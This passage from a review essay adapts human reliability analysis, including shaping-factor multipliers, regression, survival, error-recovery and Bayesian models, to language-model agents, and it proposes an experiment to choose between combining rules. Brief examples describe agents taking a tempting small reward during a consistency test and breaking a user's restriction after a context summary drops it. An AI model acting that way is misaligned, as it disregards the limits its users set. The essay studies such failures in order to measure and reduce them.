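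A later proposal, *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), still studies human reliability but uses language models to simulate the people. Xiao, Tong and colleagues object that the established methods treat shaping factors as fixed multipliers, although the factors interact and change during a real accident. They had language models play the control room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, compared with 138 in reality. However, a moderator program secretly corrected any agent whose behaviour became historically implausible, so the close match is weak evidence for the method. The criticism of fixed multipliers does not depend on the simulation, and it applies at least as well to agents, because their context changes at every step.

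### Conditions that people do not have

People also lose track of things, but an agent's context can be replaced with a summary partway through a task, which doesn't happen to a human operator's memory. *Aegis* (2025) describes agents that gathered the right information and then failed at simple operations on it, such as comparing values. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for the failed operation, it performed the operation correctly every time. A factor for context should therefore record the context's length, how much unrelated material it holds, and whether a summary has replaced earlier instructions, as happened in the inbox experiment.

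Model updates are harder to express as a factor, because an update can change the nominal error probability and every multiplier at once. Skogstad and colleagues warn that any analysis of a system that keeps learning will quickly go out of date. Models can also be withdrawn before testing is complete. Kim and colleagues could test Claude Sonnet 3.7 on only four of their six benchmarks because Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. An analyst should treat the version as part of the agent's identity, and label each multiplier with the version tested and the test date. The date is needed because changes in server load or hidden instructions can alter the results even when the version name stays the same.

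Identical copies can also fail together. Suppose one copy of an agent writes invoices, another checks them, and each gets 5% wrong. If their errors are unrelated, 0.25% of invoices are wrong and pass the check. If both copies misread the same invoices, the check catches none of the errors and 5% are wrong and pass, which is 20 times as many. A model could therefore have the right multiplier for each copy's error rate and still underestimate the pair's error rate by a factor of 20 if it assumes their errors are unrelated.

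Reliability engineers recognize a milder form of this in people. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, use the term cognitive dependency for actions that rely on the same procedures and mental models, whereas two copies of an agent share all of their training. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that if repeated runs share a hidden condition that affects their success, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than for independent runs with the same average success rate, so retrying a failed task helps less than the average suggests.

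Communication can add to the dependence. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) compares groups of eight cloned agents that interact for 30 rounds with groups that receive the same briefings but never interact. It concludes that interaction makes the copies' behaviour dependent. A model of agent errors therefore needs a separate term for the number of copies and what they share.

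### Regression with separate effects for tasks and models

The closest alternative to SPAR-H's formula is a logistic regression. For two conditions, each either absent (x = 0) or present (x = 1), the error probability P follows from:

log(P / (1 − P)) = d − θ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

Here d is the difficulty of the task and θ is the ability of the model. The first condition alone multiplies the odds of an error by e^β₁. The last term is the interaction. When both conditions are present, it multiplies the product of their separate effects by e^β₁₂. In the experiment with simulated patients, e^β₁₂ would be about 2.2 for incoherent speech and fabrication, because fabrication raised the odds multiplier for incoherent speech from 0.86 to 1.87.

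Without the conditions, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, an item response model from educational testing. Several teams have fitted the Rasch model to agents. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, fitted it to four attempts by each agent at each of 250 tasks. On a task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agent. It also predicts that the strongest agent will fail more often than it succeeds on 66 of the tasks.

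In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) modelled an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, with no interaction term. They then predicted results for pairings of language model and scaffold that they had left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a successful run has a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one; guessing gives 0.5. On a set of software repair tasks, their model reached 0.930, compared with 0.949 for a model fitted to all the data, including the results to be predicted.

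This is only limited evidence that model and scaffold effects multiply on the odds scale. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone gives an AUC of 0.852, because some tasks are much harder than others. AUC also barely distinguishes between combining rules. In a separate test, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, taking the larger of the two scored 0.937, and multiplying them scored 0.933. Because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, a model that predicts error rates of 2% and 4% scores as well as one that correctly predicts 20% and 40%. Ge and colleagues also warn that the additive rule may stop working as companies train models together with specialised scaffolds.

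Interactions between conditions also take a lot of data to estimate. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and if each interaction can differ between five models, there are 225 terms to estimate. The terms can be hard to interpret, too. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) cautions that a fitted difficulty may absorb how strict the grading is, how familiar the task is and whether it is possible.

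Two studies come close to what a shaping-factor model needs. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) models success in 1,200 rule-discovery games, with a separate baseline for each of 12 language models and a term for wrong feedback, but no interaction terms. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes an interaction between how a web shop presents its products and whether the agent reasons before choosing. Its outcome is the product the agent picks, so it does not measure errors.

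### Survival models

A survival model predicts when a run fails as well as whether it does. In the most common version, the Cox model, each condition multiplies the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can rise or fall during the run, but each condition's multiplier stays constant. Researchers need to know the step at which each run failed or, if it didn't fail, the step at which it ended.

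*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a similar model to its runs, with a separate baseline for each of the 20 steps and multipliers on the odds of taking the small reward at that step. The separate baselines are useful because about 6% of agents took the reward at the outset and about 18% did so at some point, so the average risk in each later step was below 1%. A constant hazard would understate the risk at the outset and overstate it afterward.

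An agent takes a reward at a definite step, but many agent failures can't be tied to one step. An agent may misread a file at step 8 and submit a wrong answer at step 60. Standard survival methods also treat a run cut short as no more likely to fail than one that continues. This would make agents look more reliable than they are, because an agent that has used up its budget is often stuck. In *Reveree* (2026), a test of agents that reverse-engineer software, half of the 852 failed runs ended because the budget ran out, and another quarter because the agent gave up. OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet ran out of budget in 95% of its failures. One remedy is to estimate a separate hazard for each way a run can end.

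Other work shows that this approach still needs much development. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) estimated that the hazard of an inconsistent answer was 1.87 to 2.67 times as high in high-drift conversations as in low-drift ones, depending on the statistical model. Drift is a symptom, so an engineer cannot tell from these ratios which condition to change. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a Cox model to estimate how much longer an agent can work reliably, but its survival curves are hypothetical.

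### Models of error and recovery

An agent that makes a mistake may still recover, which a model of the first failure leaves out. Wang and colleagues, in their study of dependable agents, describe a simple model with three states: on track, in error and failed. At each step:

- an agent on track makes an error with probability q
- an agent in error recovers with probability r
- an agent in error fails for good with probability b

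With q at 3% and b at 5%, raising r from 0 to 25% increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data.

The model can explain why some conditions' effects multiply when combined and others' do not. An agent in error eventually recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails first is b / (b + r). If b is 5% and r is 25%, that chance is 17%. Suppose one condition hides feedback and lowers r to 5%, while another makes mistakes harder to undo and raises b to 25%. Either condition alone triples the chance to 50%. Multiplying the two threefold increases would give 150% for both together, but the model gives 83%. The odds of failing first, b / r, do multiply. Either condition raises them fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, and both together raise them 25-fold, to 5.

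The result differs when one condition causes errors and another hinders recovery. Suppose b is 5%, and over 50 steps one condition raises q from 2% to 4% while another lowers r from 25% to 5%. The model gives failure rates of 13.8% with neither condition, 24.6% with the first, 30.8% with the second and 49.1% with both. Multiplying hazards gives a close prediction of 50.4% for both. The best scale can therefore depend on which part of the process each condition affects. CREAM's control modes also put the person in one of several states, but the analyst chooses a mode from the conditions and does not model step-to-step movement between modes.

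Fitting such a model requires labeling the state at each step, which is difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best results were 26.8% correct on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. The record of a run may not contain the information needed to label it. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent can alter a hidden configuration file while the screen stays the same, so checking only the screen would wrongly suggest that the agent had recovered. The recovery rate also depends on the kind of error. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

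*Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids labelling errors by grouping steps automatically into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying. If Q holds the probabilities of moving between these states and R the probabilities of moving from each to success, the chance of success within d steps is:

(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) R

The result is a list with one value for each starting state, and I is the identity matrix. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. To test whether they could detect violations, the researchers simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next state also depended on the previous state. A direct test for memory detected the violation in all 15 sets, but comparing predicted and actual completion times detected it in none. The method predicted new runs well, with errors of at most 5.3 percentage points, but those runs were also simulated. The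 researchers leave real records from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work.

The NRC has moved in a similar direction for people. In the method by Kichline and colleagues, analysts identify how a first failure changes the factors that affect the next action, for example by leaving less time for it. In the quick version, each such change adds its own chance of failure. If the second action has an error probability of 1% and two changes add chances of 10% and 5%, the total error probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 15%.

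### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents conditions and events as points, with arrows from causes to effects. Each point has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, and the probability of a whole set of events is the product of the relevant entries:

P(all events) = product of P(event | its direct causes)

Suppose an agent's session runs so long that the scaffold summarises the history, and the summary drops the user's restriction 60% of the time. The agent breaks the restriction in 45% of runs where the summary drops it and 5% of runs where the summary keeps it. The probability of a violation is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 29%. If an engineer improves the summaries so that only 10% drop the restriction, the probability falls to 9%, and the engineer does not have to re-estimate the two violation rates.

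Such a network can avoid counting the same effect twice because it separates the harm that session length causes through the summary from any harm it causes directly. But the probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. An event with five direct causes, each with three levels, needs 243 probabilities. Logs of ordinary use may also fit several arrangements of the arrows, so researchers need experiments or expert judgment to choose between them.

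Reliability engineers already use these networks for industrial risks. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites one for offshore well blowouts, with probabilities that change over time. No one seems to have fitted one to the runs of language model agents yet.

### The case for and against simple multipliers

Anyone can check simple multipliers. If an estimate rises tenfold, the analyst can point to the entry responsible, and a colleague can dispute it. Simple multipliers also need far less data. With eight factors at three levels each, researchers can estimate every multiplier from 17 settings (one ordinary setting and two adverse levels for each factor), whereas testing every combination would take 6,561.

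Rough models can also be good enough for ranking. Kim and colleagues' regression explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement of agents for 87% of the configurations held out from the fit. Although their regression is more complex than a table of multipliers, an engineer who only wants to know which condition to fix first may not need accurate probabilities either. However, a ranking based on single conditions could miss one that does harm only in combination with others, as incoherent speech did in the medical experiment.

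A stronger objection is that a table listing only single multipliers would be falsely precise. The multiplier of 3.8 for changed requests in Gupta's test of Gemini 2.0 Flash rests on only 24 failures. Even if the runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would extend from about 1.5 to 10. Multiplying three multipliers of this size and uncertainty gives 55, with an interval from about 10 to 290.

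Multipliers for agents also go out of date quickly. Skogstad and colleagues note that analysts still use numbers from THERP's 1983 handbook, but a multiplier for long contexts measured on GPT-4.1 in 2025 would have been badly wrong for most of the models that Busch and colleagues tested a year later. Developers would have to remeasure the multipliers and rerank the conditions for each release.

Agents are much easier to test than reactor crews, who get tired, remember the last exercise and have to take time away from their work at the plant. A researcher can start an agent on the same task thousands of times, under any chosen conditions, and it will have no memory of earlier attempts. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for testing an agent on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so one attempt at a task costs about a dollar or less.

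### An experiment to decide between the rules

The experiment needs two operating conditions, which could be the amount of unrelated earlier work in the context (none, 100,000 tokens or 400,000 tokens) and the share of tool calls that return a fault (0%, 10% or 30%). Running 200 tasks 10 times each under all nine combinations takes 18,000 runs per model, which would cost roughly $13,000 to $18,000 before the extra cost of longer contexts.

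*Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) is one precedent for the design. It tests 48 combinations of design choices for agent software and examines whether the effect of one choice depends on another. No study of this kind has yet counted errors under adverse conditions and used the counts to predict errors in untested combinations.

A pilot should first find levels at which each condition clearly raises the failure rate without pushing it near 100%, and it should also help choose the tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) separates tasks that an agent always solves or always fails from those with mixed results. The mixed ones are the most useful for measuring the effect of a change in conditions. The final results should exclude the pilot runs, because tasks chosen for their mixed results in one set of runs will have somewhat different success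 rates in the next.

Researchers would then fit each rule to the five combinations in which at most one condition is adverse, with a separate baseline for every task, and predict the other four. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of runs under ordinary conditions, in 25% with the longest history and in 30% with the most faults. For a task with these rates, the rules predict the following failure rates with both:

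- adding probabilities: 45%
- multiplying odds: 56%
- multiplying hazards: 62%
- multiplying probabilities: 75%

The two closest predictions, from odds and hazards, differ by 6 percentage points. With 2,000 independent runs per combination, that gap is about twice its standard error, and the other three combinations add evidence. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the analysis must allow for the conditions affecting some tasks more strongly than others.

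A regression cannot estimate interactions from runs with only one adverse condition. Researchers could instead fit it to eight of the nine combinations and predict the one left out, repeating this for each of the four combinations with both adverse conditions. A model of error and recovery could predict all four from the single-condition runs if someone labelled the steps in those runs, though it would still need a rule for combining the conditions' effects on any probability they both change.

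The score should depend on the values of the predicted probabilities, not only on their order as AUC does. A logarithmic score does this by penalising a model more the less probability it gave to what happened. Before the main runs, the researchers should decide how large an error they will tolerate, for example 3 percentage points on average, and prefer the simplest rule that meets this limit. They should also alternate the nine combinations over the same days, in case the service changes.

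The last step is to repeat the experiment on a language model from another company and on the next release of the original one. The multipliers will probably change. If the same rule still predicts the effects of combined conditions, developers could update the shaping-factor model after each release by testing only one condition at a time.
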